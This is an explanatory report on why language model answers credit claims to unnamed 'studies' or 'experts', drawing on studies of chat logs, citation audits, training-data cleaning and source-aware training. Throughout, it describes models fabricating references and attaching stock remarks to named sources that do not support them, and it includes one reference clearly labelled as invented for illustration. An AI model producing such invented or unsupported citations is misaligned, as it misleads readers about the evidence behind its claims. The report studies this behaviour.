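# Vague attribution in language model answers: why models say "studies show" without naming a source

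## What is vague attribution, and how does it differ from a missing or a false source?

Vague attribution means crediting a claim to an authority without naming it, as in "studies show", "experts agree" or "research suggests". Journalists, advertisers and students write this way, and so do large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. A model's answer may contain many claims that rest on published work but name almost none of it. The citation gap consists of the claims that rest on published work but for which the answer names no source that a reader could find. Vague attribution is an easy part of this gap to overlook because the phrase appears where a source would normally go.

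A single claim from psychology is enough to separate vague attribution from its neighbours: spaced practice improves retention. A student who studies a list of French words on Monday and again on Thursday will tend to remember more of them later than a student who spends the same total time on the list in one sitting. If someone asks an assistant how to study, the assistant could put the claim in any of these ways:

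1. "Spaced practice improves retention."
2. "Studies show that spaced practice improves retention."
3. "A 2006 review found that spaced practice improves retention."
4. "Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks*, *Psychological Bulletin*, volume 132, pages 354–380, found that spaced practice improves retention."
5. "Harland and Voss (2009), in *Spacing Intervals and Durable Learning*, *Journal of Educational Psychology*, volume 101, pages 512–530, found that spaced practice improves retention." (This reference is an invention, made up for the example. There is no such paper.)

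### What each version commits the writer to

Whether the bare claim is true depends only on whether spacing helps memory. A reader can look it up in a textbook or try it out, though the sentence doesn't suggest where to start. Because the claim is about memory and not the research on it, it can't misreport the research. The source is missing, which is fine for much ordinary knowledge.

Adding "studies show" to a claim adds a second requirement for the sentence to be true, which is that more than one study exists and that those studies found the effect. Research on spaced practice meets this requirement. Cepeda and colleagues gathered 271 comparisons between spaced study and massed study (everything in one uninterrupted session), and only 12 showed no benefit or a negative effect from spacing. "Studies show" would be false in front of a claim that nobody has tested.

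A vague attribution can also mislead while being true. Cepeda and colleagues describe a 1996 review by Moss in which only a third of the studies on intellectual skills such as mathematical computation showed a benefit from spacing, and half showed no effect. On that evidence, "studies show that spaced practice helps with mathematics" is true because some studies did show it, but it misleads because most didn't. A reader has no good way to catch this. Confirming the sentence takes a literature search, and it is even harder to refute because the reader would have to establish that no such studies exist.

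"A 2006 review" gives the reader a year and a type of publication to search with. It fits the *Psychological Bulletin* paper by Cepeda and his co-authors, which PubMed, the US index of medical literature, lists as a review from May 2006. But it could also describe other work. The Association for Psychological Science's *Temporal Spacing and Learning* is a general overview of the same subject, apparently from about the same time, since its reference list shows the Cepeda paper as still in press. That list also contains a 2006 manuscript on optimizing distributed practice, by an overlapping team. A reader who searches for "2006 review spaced practice" could find any of these and not know whether it was the one the assistant relied on.

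With the full reference, the reader no longer has to guess which study is meant. The PubMed record for *Distributed practice in verbal recall tasks* (2006) matches it on title, journal, volume and pages, and adds a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for an article. Such a reference can still get a detail wrong, or the paper may not contain what the sentence attributes to it.

A reader can't tell that the Harland and Voss reference is fake just by looking at it. It has the same format as the real one, and *Psychological Bulletin* and *Journal of Educational Psychology* are both real journals. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes the individually convincing parts that models combine in such references: a real venue with a title it never published, plausible surnames from the right field in a combination that matches no paper, a well-formed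 DOI that leads nowhere, and a title that closely paraphrases a real one. An early study by Walters and Wilder, summarized in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), found that fabricated references often paired real authors' names with fictitious titles, so recognizing a name may make a reader more likely to be fooled.

*GhostCite* (2026) notes that citation errors, including references to works that never existed, were a persistent problem in academic publishing long before chatbots, mostly through carelessness. It says models are so good at producing references to non-existent works because academic references follow rigid templates, which are easy to imitate without knowing anything about the work cited.

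### Three tests for a source

The tests are these: does the work exist, can a reader find it from what the answer gives, and does it support the claim?

It helps to ask separately whether a source exists, whether a reader can find it, and whether it supports the claim, because a source can pass one of these tests and fail the next. The studies behind "Studies show that spaced practice improves retention" are real, but the sentence gives the reader nothing to search for, so the reader can't tell from the sentence alone whether they support the claim. The Harland and Voss source doesn't exist, so there is nothing to find or check.

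Some references point to real papers but get the details wrong. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) treats these as a separate failure from references to papers that do not exist. If a reference dated the Cepeda review to 2008 and placed it in a different journal, the review would still exist, but the reader might never find it. Researchers don't always make this distinction in the same way. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports a study by Ansari of 100 "fabricated" citations in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference. Ansari classed 66 of them as total fabrications and 27 as partial corruptions of the details, and found that all 100 combined more than one kind of fault. In this report, "fabricated reference" means only a reference to a work that does not exist.

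*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) introduced a standard for testing whether a source supports a statement, called "Attributable to Identified Sources". It defines the standard first for a single self-contained proposition, then extends it to sentences whose meaning depends on context. For example, "It improves retention" can't be compared with any paper until the reader knows what "it" refers to. A sentence attributed only to "studies" doesn't meet the standard, because there is no identified source to compare it with.

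In the real reference, Cepeda and colleagues found that people recalled 47.3% of the material on the final test after spaced study and 36.7% after massed study, averaged over all the delays before the test. This strongly supports a claim about recall of words, facts and passages. It doesn't quite support the unqualified claim that "spaced practice improves retention", and a strict checker would ask for a narrower sentence, because the review covered only verbal memory tasks that ended in a recall test.

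If an assistant cited the paper for the claim that spacing helps with mathematics, the citation would be unsupported, because the paper is real and easy to find but does not say this. The paper does mention Moss's results on mathematics, but those count against the claim. The paper also does not support the claim that longer gaps are always better, because the best gap depended on how long people had to remember the material. For tests 2 to 28 days later, a gap of one day between study sessions did better than a gap of 1 to 15 minutes, while gaps longer than a day seemed to do somewhat worse.

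### Weasel words before chatbots

Appeals to unnamed authorities are called "weasel words" or, more politely, "anonymous authority." The writer Stewart Chaplin used "weasel words" in a 1900 short story, drawing on the image of a weasel that sucks out an egg and leaves the shell.

Wikipedia's editors were tagging such phrases long before chatbots wrote them. In *Finding Hedges by Chasing Weasels*, Ganter and Strube (2009) collected copies of Wikipedia from 2006 to 2008 and used the editors' tags to train a program that detects weasel words. They found that many of the phrases fell into three groups: subjects without a specific number ("some people", "experts", "many"), passive constructions ("it is believed") and adverbs such as "often" and "probably". People don't fully agree on what counts as a weasel word. When four annotators labelled the same 50 sentences, their agreement was 0.65 on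 a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Ganter and Strube treat weasel words as close relatives of hedges, which writers use to avoid fully committing to a claim. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) lists vague references to "experts" as a form of bias for nearly the opposite reason, which is that they can add weight to a claim by implying that many people, or people whose opinion matters, agree with the writer. Both descriptions seem right, because "experts say" lets the writer avoid committing to the claim and makes it sound better supported than "I think" would.

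Vague attribution is also common in professional writing. *FactAppeal* (2025), a study of how news articles support factual statements, found that when a sentence mentions a source, the source is named 64% of the time and unnamed 35%. News reports and expert documents were the largest group of unnamed sources. Statements that mentioned no source were nearly twice as common as statements that did. So a model trained on human writing has many unsourced claims and unnamed sources to learn from, whatever effect the rest of its training has.

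Citing unnamed experts is sometimes legitimate. Palomar College's *Unidentified Experts*, a teaching page on fallacies, allows "scholars agree" when most or all experts in a field find an argument convincing and the writer gives the argument. The reader can then judge the evidence, and crediting it to one or two scholars would be misleading. The fallacy is to claim this kind of agreement without giving the evidence.

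Naming a source is no substitute for evidence either. *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether models can spot bias triggers in news, illustrates this with two example sentences. In one, Dr Helena Marsh, a "leading nutrition expert", warns that a new formula is "potentially devastating" for children. In the other, Dr Marsh, now described as the leader of a 2023 study in *The Lancet*, reports a 12% increase in adverse outcomes in a sample of 4,200. *BAIT* counts only the warning as authority bias, because it relies on her credential instead of evidence.

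A name gives the reader somebody to ask about. *Expert Authority and Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) lists the questions that the philosopher Douglas Walton proposed for any appeal to an expert. They include how credible the expert is, whether the claim is within the expert's field, what exactly the expert asserted, and whether the expert is personally reliable. A reader who is told only that "experts agree" can't begin to answer any of these. Walton also asks whether the claim is consistent with what other experts assert. The reader can still pursue that question, but has to find the other experts unaided.

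### What Wikipedia's editors find in AI-written text

The most detailed description of vague attribution in machine-written prose comes from the Wikipedia volunteers who clean it up. Their advice page on signs of AI writing has an entry that lists "industry reports", "observers have cited", "experts argue" and "some critics argue" among the words to watch.

The entry also covers a subtler fault, inflating the number of sources. Chatbots present the view of one or two sources as widely held, or write of "scholars" and cite a single person. For example, a July 2025 edit to the article on BRICS, the group of emerging economies, described a passage on terrorism as "widely interpreted as aimed at Islamabad" on the basis of a single article in *The Indian Express*. Another edit referred to toy industry publications "such as" two titles, but cited only those two. In cases like these, the reader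 can find the source, but nothing supports the suggestion that there are others.

The page is good evidence that the pattern occurs, but weak evidence of how often. It is an advice page that the wider Wikipedia community has not reviewed, and it contains examples but no counts. Its introduction also includes a warning that people write this way too.

As of October 2026, Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing does not list vague attribution among the most common signs in new AI text, but it does list canned emphasis on source attribution and media coverage. The page suggests that newer chatbots that can search the web may attach a stock remark to a named source ("Roger Ebert highlighted the lasting influence") whether or not the source contains anything close to it. An August 2025 edit about a restaurant in Adelaide credited coverage by ABC News and supplied a reference that did not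 exist. If the editors are right, fewer phrases like "experts argue" would not by itself mean better sourcing, because some answers that would once have left the source unnamed would now name one that does not support the claim or does not exist.

### How an assistant is made

Developers first train a base model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. On their advice page about signs of AI writing, Wikipedia editors guess that this training makes prose more generic. Specific facts are statistically rare and generic phrases are common, so "inventor of the first train-coupling device" tends to become "a revolutionary titan of industry". By the same logic, "Cepeda and colleagues (2006)" would tend to become "studies show". The editors' theory is about AI style in general, and they report no experiment on references.

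A base model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers, judgements by people or other AI systems about which of two answers is better, and tasks that a program can grade.

A language model can answer from memory, using only its weights and the user's question. It then produces a reference the way it produces any other text, by predicting tokens, and looks nothing up. Many assistants can also use retrieval, in which software fetches documents during the answer, usually through a web search, and adds their text to the model's input. The model can then copy the author's name and the title from that text, but it may not, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* found invented web addresses even in answers where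 the model had real search results.

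## How often do model answers leave their sources unnamed?

Chat assistants appeal to outside authority far more often than they link to a source. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) searched several hundred thousand answers from real conversations and found that 31.9% invoked research, experts, reports or some other authority, while 1.33% contained a written-out web address. The 31.9% includes answers that named the authority, so it doesn't measure how common vague attribution is.

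### Counts from real conversations

The conversations come from two collections. ShareChat contains conversations that people shared publicly, and Biswas and Lin used the English ones with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to have them collected. The researchers paired each answer with the user's next message, then used a language model to select the pairs in which the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Of the 368,644 answers left, 117,715 contained attribution language and 4,889 contained a web address. Counting formatted links and any source lists saved with the conversation raises the second number only to 5,372.

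Biswas and Lin call such wording a "verification signifier", meaning that it suggests there is evidence without showing it. Their example is "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday", which doesn't let the reader check the date as a link to the notice would. The term is broader than vague attribution, because a reader who knows which agency it is could probably find the notice. A full reference to the Cepeda review without a link could also count as attribution without a web address.

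Even so, few of the appeals to authority in these answers came with a link. If all 4,889 web addresses had appeared in answers with attribution language, they would have covered only about 4% of those answers. Answers that invoked research or experts were also hardly more likely to include a web address than answers that didn't (a correlation of 0.03).

The 31.9% figure comes from flagging answers that contain phrases on a list. When one person checked about 20 of the flagged answers, only about two-thirds contained attribution. Applying that rate to the whole collection lowers the estimate to 21.4%. Because changing one decision in such a small sample noticeably changes the result, Biswas and Lin also tried a range of error rates, which gave estimates from 14% to 27%. These corrections only remove false positives. Nobody checked the unflagged answers, so the number of missed appeals to authority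 is unknown.

The 1.33% figure has a different problem, because saved conversations don't always include everything the user saw. The ChatGPT and Gemini records in ShareChat have no separate field for sources, so a list of sources beside an answer could have disappeared when the conversation was saved. Missing source fields can matter a lot. Only 0.5% of answers from Perplexity, an assistant built around web search, contained a web address in the text. But Perplexity's records do have separate fields for sources, and among its answers with citation-like wording (10.3% of the total), Biswas and Lin found that about 60% had a link or a saved source. The other 40% had neither in the record, though the user may still have seen one on screen.

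The rates also varied between assistants. Attribution language appeared in 47% of Grok's answers, well above the overall figure. That count includes named authorities, and people may use Grok for different kinds of questions, so it doesn't show that Grok is unusually prone to vague attribution. ChatGPT models that reason at length before answering provided a link or saved source slightly less often than other ChatGPT models (1.36% against 1.87%), but the models came out at different times and people may have used them for different tasks.

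All of these answers came from finished assistants, so the study can't show whether a base model writes "studies show" more or less often than the assistant built from it.

### An experiment that forbade references

A controlled experiment could avoid some of these problems by giving every model the same questions. M.Z. Naser, an engineering researcher at Clemson University, did this with ten models from seven developers in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*. Naser chose 101 topics from structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and AI and language processing, ranging from the seismic design of steel frames to CRISPR gene editing. The models had no search tool, so they answered from memory.

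Naser prompted each model on the topics in three ways. The first set of prompts requested at least eight papers, with the title, authors, journal or conference, and year of each, and told the model to cite only papers it was confident existed. In the second set, Naser supplied a list of papers and asked the model to choose five. In the third, Naser asked the model to explain the topic without references. Across the ten models, the third set produced 3,030 answers, none with a formal reference, while the whole experiment produced 69,557 references.

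Naser concludes that models don't cite spontaneously, and that they fabricate references because they are asked for them. The prompts in the paper's appendix don't support the first conclusion. In the last set, the models were told "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references", and the question repeated the ban. The zero result shows that all ten models can follow an instruction not to cite. Testing what they do by default would require a prompt about the topic that doesn't mention references.

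The way Naser counted references would also have hidden any vague attribution. For these answers, the software counted a reference only if it had at least two of the following:

- an author and year in a recognizable format
- the name of a journal or conference
- a DOI, or a volume and page number

"Studies show" and "a Harvard study" have none of these, and "Cepeda and colleagues (2006)" has only one. An answer could therefore have named the researchers behind every study it relied on and still counted as having no references. The prompt asked for "key findings" in the model's own words, and a model could easily introduce those with "research has found". The 3,030 answers may contain many such phrases, but Naser didn't count them.

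The experiment does rule out the simple explanation that models leave out references because they can't produce them, since the same models wrote thousands of references when Naser asked.

Not asking a model for references may reduce fabricated ones without making its answers more reliable. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot, using prompts that were more or less strict about citations. Documents from stricter prompts had more references that were invalid or inconsistent with database records, while those from prompts without such requirements more often contained unsupported claims.

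That is an average of nine documents per system, so the study is too small to show how often either problem occurs. If the pattern holds up, removing the request for references mostly replaces fabricated references with unsupported claims that have no reference. Those claims are harder to check, because a reader can discover a fabricated reference by searching for it but has nothing to search for when no reference is given.

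### How many of the references were real?

A reference helps only if the reader can find the work. Naser's software looked up each of the 69,557 references in three scholarly databases (Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar) and scored the best match from 0 to 100. The title contributed up to 60 points, and the authors and year up to 20 each. In the paper's main results, references scoring below 80 count as "hallucinated", and their share ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

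A score of 80 is demanding because of how the software compared titles. It divided the number of words the two titles shared by the number of distinct words across both. The full title of the Cepeda review is *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks: A Review and Quantitative Synthesis*. Suppose a model gives the right authors and year but leaves out everything after the colon, as people often do. The titles then share 6 of 11 words, which earns about 33 of 60 points. With full marks for the authors and year, the total is 73, so a usable reference to a real paper counts as hallucinated.

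Naser also reports the results with a lower threshold of 65, and they look very different:

| Model | Unmatched at a threshold of 80 | Unmatched at a threshold of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
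| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Changing the threshold lowers the share of unmatched references across all ten models from 41.7% to 17.4%. The gap between the best and worst models also shrinks, from a factor of five to about two and a half. At both thresholds, GPT-5-mini does better than the older GPT-4o-mini, but Haiku 4.5 does worse than the older Haiku 3.5, so a newer model isn't always more accurate. The full ranking is less reliable, since Kimi K2.5 is sixth at one threshold and last at the other.

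The lower threshold is probably closer to the truth. Naser asked GPT-4.1-mini, this time with web search, to look for 75 references that had scored between 65 and 79, and it judged 71 to be real. It judged 8 to be real in another 75 that had scored lower. This is one model checking the work of others, and a person might have disagreed with some of its judgements. But if it was roughly right, most of the references counted as hallucinated in the paper's headline figures were real, because 58.3% of them scored between 65 and 79.

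Another 31% scored between 50 and 64. Naser describes these as corrupted versions of real titles. They may be real papers with wrong details or invented papers with titles close to a real one, and the score can't distinguish the two. Only 6% resembled nothing in the databases. The two GPT-5 models had fewer unmatched references than most, but about a third of those were only loosely similar to real work, compared with 1–3% for nearly every other model. This is why lowering the threshold helps GPT-5-mini so little.

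The rates in the table may also be too low. Naser asked for "recent" papers in some prompts and "seminal" papers in others, and reports that 74.1% of the recent references and 55.0% of the seminal ones were hallucinated. The rate over all 69,557 references was 41.7%, which is lower than both, so the total must include other references. According to the paper, it covers all the answers, including those in which the models chose papers from a list, and a model that copies a reference from its prompt will rarely get it wrong. So the models were probably less accurate from memory than the table suggests.

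The supplied lists may also affect the paper's practical advice. Naser found that a title given by only one model matched a real record 16.5% of the time, while a title given by three or more models matched 95.6% of the time. Asking one model repeatedly also helped. References that appeared in at least two of three attempts matched 88.9% of the time, against 28.6% for those that appeared once. It makes sense that models agree more often on papers that exist. But if several models were choosing from the same supplied list, some of their agreement comes from the list, and checking for agreement would work less well for someone who asks for references from scratch.

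The differences between fields are easier to interpret, at least in direction. At the strict threshold, the models hallucinated least on AI and language processing (26.6%) and most on structural engineering (50.1%), with biomedicine (39.4%) and climate science (41.8%) in between. Naser suggests that the models saw far more AI papers in training because AI researchers post their work openly online, while structural engineers publish mostly in subscription journals. Naser deliberately left out models that specialize in reasoning and very large frontier systems such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest assistants of 2026.

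### How to count an unnamed source

Measuring vague attribution properly requires counting individual claims. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, six of which rest on published work. One of the six has a full reference, two begin with "studies show", and three have no attribution. Five of the six are in the citation gap, and two of those five are vaguely attributed. Biswas and Lin's method would record only that the answer contained attribution language, and it would record the same for an answer with a single "research suggests" in twenty paragraphs.

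A list of phrases is still the obvious way to start. Biswas and Lin collected candidate phrases from research on how writers express doubt and refer to evidence, checked what they matched in real conversations, and revised the ones that often produced false matches. For example, they stopped treating "think" as a sign of uncertainty, because people often use it to describe an action or introduce an opinion. The word "research" causes a similar problem, because it refers to an authority in "research shows that spacing helps" but not in "research the company before your interview".

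A program trained on labelled examples can use the rest of the sentence as context. Ganter and Strube trained their weasel-word detector this way, but it covered more than vague attribution, including words such as "often" and "probably" that only soften a claim. Anyone using it to measure vague attribution would have to exclude those words first. And since people disagree about what counts as a weasel word, even a perfect detector's results would depend somewhat on who labelled its training examples.

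Neither method checks whether the source is named somewhere else. "Studies show that spaced practice improves retention (Cepeda et al., 2006)" contains the phrase but isn't vague, because the reader can find the review. A good count would need a second step, in which a person or program checks whether the same claim has a named source. *FactAppeal* separated named from unnamed sources in this way for news articles, and the same approach would allow a direct comparison between journalists and chat assistants. That comparison would also have to include claims with no attribution, since these are part of the citation gap too.

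Researchers would also need a better way to check the count for errors. For another of their measures, which labels how users reply, Biswas and Lin propose having at least two people independently label a sample of cases, including both those the software flagged and those it didn't. Doing the same for attribution would show how many phrases the software misses. Researchers could then compare models fairly by asking each the same questions without mentioning references. Neither Biswas and Lin nor Naser did this. Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it would take more care, because a base model may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it.

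Any list of phrases will also go out of date. According to Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, the word "delve" was very common in ChatGPT's prose in 2023 and early 2024, then dropped off sharply in 2025. If "studies show" declined in the same way, a count based on a fixed list would fall even if models were just as vague about their sources in different words.

The wording seems to be changing. The editors' October 2026 short list of the most common signs omits vague attribution but includes disclaimers about whether sources are available and how to use them, so the editors now seem to see the disclaimers more often. Their impression comes from text that people tried to add to an encyclopedia, though, not from answers to questions.

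The page still includes vague attribution, though. Its entry on the sign cites a November 2025 edit about how "modern researchers" regard the Kwararafa, a historical confederacy in West Africa. Some newer examples appear under other headings. The short list also includes vague statements that two things are "associated" or "connected", and one example is a July 2026 draft about the composer Hans Vermeersch. It says that "contemporary material associated with the ensemble documents performances" in four countries. The sentence doesn't identify the material or who produced it, and a search for "studies", "experts" or "research" would miss it.

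## Why can a model know a claim without knowing where it came from?

A model can learn from thousands of web pages that spaced practice improves retention, and most of those pages don't name a study. Some pages that do point to a study lose the link before training begins. Training then gives the model much more practice at the claim than at the details of any one reference.

### What cleaning removes

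Before training, developers extract the text of web pages, discard spam and duplicates, and strip out formatting. Few companies publish the details, so the best evidence comes from open projects. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta prepared the data for its first LLaMA models. The researchers took scientific papers from arXiv, a public archive of preprints, and deleted the bibliography and everything before the first section, which is normally where the title, authors and abstract are. The models therefore trained on the body of each paper without its title or the list of works it cited.

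"LLaMA: Open and Efficient Foundation Language Models" describes removing the hyperlinks from Wikipedia articles in the training data. It also describes training a classifier to recognize the kind of web page that Wikipedia cites, and discarding pages that didn't fit. So Wikipedia's references helped decide which pages the model learned from, but the training data no longer linked those pages to particular claims.

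Papers from arXiv made up only 2.5% of LLaMA's training mix and Wikipedia only 4.5%, while web pages made up a larger share. Web pages also supply 76% of the 5.93 trillion tokens in Dolma 3, the training mix that the Allen Institute for AI describes in *Olmo 3* (2025). The cleaning software keeps a page's text but discards its HTML, the code that tells a browser how to display the page, so the addresses of its links are lost.

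Suppose a blog post says "a recent review found that spacing helps" and links "a recent review" to the Cepeda paper. A reader can click through to the source. Cleaning removes the link and keeps the words, so the model trains on a vague attribution even though the blogger identified the source. This follows from how text extraction works, but neither *LLaMA* nor the cleaning section of *Olmo 3* reports how often it happens.

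Removing duplicates can also hide where a claim started. The Dolma 3 team cut its web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. It kept the most recently crawled page from each group of near-identical pages. If a blog copies a university's page on study skills, this process may keep the blog's copy and remove the university's original.

The team also deleted repeated passages of 500 bytes or more from the web text, keeping at least one copy. A single reference is usually shorter than that, so this step shouldn't remove the Cepeda reference just because many pages cite it. It could remove extra copies of a long reference list that appears word for word on several pages.

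Dolma 3 probably still contains many reference lists, because 13.6% of its tokens come from academic PDFs and *Olmo 3* doesn't list deleting bibliographies among the cleaning steps for PDFs. The lists probably lost their links, since the team converted the PDFs to plain text with the tool described in *olmOCR* (2025) and then removed web addresses.

Cleaning can't be the whole explanation for missing sources. A sentence such as "Cepeda and colleagues (2006) found that spacing helps" passes through these steps intact, and the models in Naser's audit couldn't have produced real references from memory if their training data had contained none. The removals are well documented, but their effect on how a model writes is an inference. Measuring that effect would require training two models on the same pages, with links and reference lists kept for one and removed for the other.

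### What next-token prediction rewards

Even if developers kept every source, the training objective wouldn't require the model to connect it to the claim. For a page made up of the tokens x₁, x₂, … x_T, the training software calculates a penalty, called the loss:

loss = −Σ log P(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

P is the probability the model gave each actual next token, given the tokens before it. The software then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. A page's address, author and date affect the loss only if they appear among the page's tokens. Every page adjusts the same weights, and the software keeps no record of which page the model learned each thing from. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) similarly point out in *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* that the objective doesn't model truth.

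A made-up example shows why this favours vague attribution. Suppose 10,000 pages in the training data state that spaced practice improves retention. Of these, 300 name one of 40 different studies, 2,000 use a phrase like "research shows", and the rest give no source.

| How the page supports the claim (invented numbers) | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No attribution | 7,700 | 77% |
| "Research shows" or similar | 2,000 | 20% |
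| Names any of the 40 studies | 300 | 3% |
| Names one particular study, on average | 7.5 | 0.075% |

A model that matched these frequencies exactly would be about 267 times as likely to write "research shows" as to name a particular study (2,000 ÷ 7.5). The ratio would be lower for a famous study, but if a third of the 300 pages named the Cepeda review, the model would still be 20 times as likely to write "research shows" as to name it.

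The result holds even when writers name most of the sources they mention, as *FactAppeal* found in news articles. At those rates, an unnamed source would still be about 22 times as likely as any one of 40 equally popular studies, because "research shows" fits all 40 studies and the named references are divided among them.

Whether the model names a study also depends on how it chooses its words. If it always picks the most likely option, it will never name one in this example, even though it was trained on 300 pages that do. If it chooses in proportion to the probabilities, it will name one in about 3% of answers.

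A real model doesn't look up counts like these, and its predictions depend on the context. If the text so far looks like a journal article, a formal reference becomes much more likely, because journal articles are full of them. If the user asks for a reference, "research shows" becomes a poor continuation, and the probability is split mainly among the 40 studies. Post-training can change the probabilities again. The example explains why a base model writing ordinary prose would tend towards vague attribution, but it isn't a measurement. The Allen Institute has released its training mix, so researchers could do the count for real claims.

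### Claims are easier to repeat than references

A model can learn that spaced study works better than cramming from pages that word the claim very differently. One page might say that cramming is a waste of time, and another that you should spread your revision over several days. Training on either page makes the model more likely to state the claim, which it can do in its own words. But a reference such as "Psychological Bulletin, volume 132, pages 354–380" is useful only if the details are right, and a page that discusses the review without giving its volume number doesn't help the model learn the number.

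If this is correct, models should be better at references that appear more often in their training data. Niimi (2025) tested this in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, using citation counts as a stand-in for how often a reference appears. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without a search tool, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, then checked the 100 references by hand in Google Scholar. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

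Among the real papers, references to highly cited work were much more accurate. The correlation between the logarithm of a paper's citation count and the similarity of the model's reference to the correct one was 0.75 (1 would be perfect). This fits Naser's finding that models did worse when asked for "recent" papers than for "seminal" ones.

Niimi also compared papers above and below the median of 818 citations. On a scale where 2 is completely correct and 0 is fabricated, the more cited half averaged 1.245 and the less cited half 0.725. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a paper that doesn't exist has no citations. The averages imply that at least 14 of the 17 fabricated references were in the less cited half. If all 17 were, the gap among real papers would shrink from 0.52 to about 0.16. The correlation doesn't have this problem, since it leaves out the fabricated references.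 (It covers 81 papers, though the scores imply that 83 were real, and Niimi doesn't explain the difference.)

Niimi concludes that GPT-4.1 reproduces references almost word for word for papers with more than roughly 1,000 citations. The exact threshold, 1,248, is the citation count of the least cited paper with a near-perfect reference, so it doesn't mark the point where the model becomes reliable. Niimi's fitted line predicts a similarity of about 0.76 at 1,248 citations, and a reference that scored 0.80 had invented co-authors and the wrong journal, volume and pages. Even for a paper with 12,218 citations, GPT-4.1 gave the wrong year, journal, volume and pages, and one wrong author.

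*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025), an extended version of the study, examines which details the model got right in the 68 partly correct references. Accuracy on titles and first authors rose steadily with citation counts. Journal names and full lists of co-authors were almost always wrong until papers had around 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers were unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi's explanation is that people often mention a title or first author in ordinary text but rarely give a volume number outside a reference list. This fits the idea that a model needs to see exact details many times to learn them.

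Niimi found no relationship between a paper's citation count and whether the model got its year right, and suggests that the model guesses a year from when the topic was popular. A simpler explanation is that the model may have copied the year from the prompt, which included a sample entry dated 2023. All four of the faulty references that Niimi prints beside the correct versions are dated 2023, but the real papers came out between 2020 and 2022.

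A model can get a reference wrong even after seeing it many times, because similar references can blend together. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, both heavily cited. GPT-4.1 credited the same group with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", a title that belongs to neither paper.

The study covered only one model and one field. Niimi didn't measure how often any reference appeared in the training data, which OpenAI doesn't publish, so citation counts are a reasonable substitute but not proof. The study also tested only what the model could produce when asked. A model might have memorized the Cepeda reference perfectly and still write "studies show" because that phrase is more likely.

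### Models trained to keep their sources

If models lose sources because training doesn't require them to keep any, a different kind of training should help. Few researchers have tried this. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviews 134 papers on getting models to support their text with evidence. It found only 25 approaches that relied on what the model had learned in training, and 72% of these only evaluated existing models, leaving about seven that changed the model or its data.

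Galactica, a 2022 model by Taylor and colleagues, was an early attempt to teach a model to cite papers. It trained on scientific papers with their citations kept in place between special markers, so predicting the next token sometimes meant predicting which paper the writer had cited. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) point out in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* that this covers only citations of scientific articles. It also teaches a model which paper a scientist would cite for a claim, which may not be where the model learned it.

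Khalifa and colleagues wanted a model to cite the training document that contained the fact it gave as an answer. They generated 100,000 short documents about fictitious people ("Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams") and gave each document an ID made from parts of the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". Each fact appeared in only one document. They continued training TinyLlama, a small 1.1-billion-parameter model, on all the documents. They then used examples from half of the documents to teach it to answer questions and cite the document's ID, and tested it with questions from the other half.

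When the ID appeared only at the end of each document, the model answered over 80% of the test questions correctly but was poor at giving the source. The researchers suggest that it had learned to connect the ID with the whole document, while each question was about a single fact. Putting the ID after every sentence worked much better, and the model's first choice of source was then right for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly.

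Even then, the model was much better at facts than at sources. With random eight-digit IDs after every sentence, it answered 95.9% of the questions correctly, but its first choice of source was right for only 39.8% of those correct answers. The software let it produce only IDs that existed, so it couldn't invent a source.

The researchers also repeated the facts in two ways. Copying facts into more documents made the model better at answering but no better at giving the source. Repeating each document with its sentences shuffled improved both. The spaced-practice claim is like the facts copied into more documents, since it appears on many pages with different sources or none. Each new page makes the claim easier to learn without making any one source easier to remember. Of all the evidence here, this experiment comes closest to testing that explanation directly, although it used tiny artificial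 documents.

Putting the document's ID after every sentence increased the amount of training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Another method put the ID at the end of the document and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before giving the ID. This harmed the model less, and it still identified sources reasonably well, but every answer was longer.

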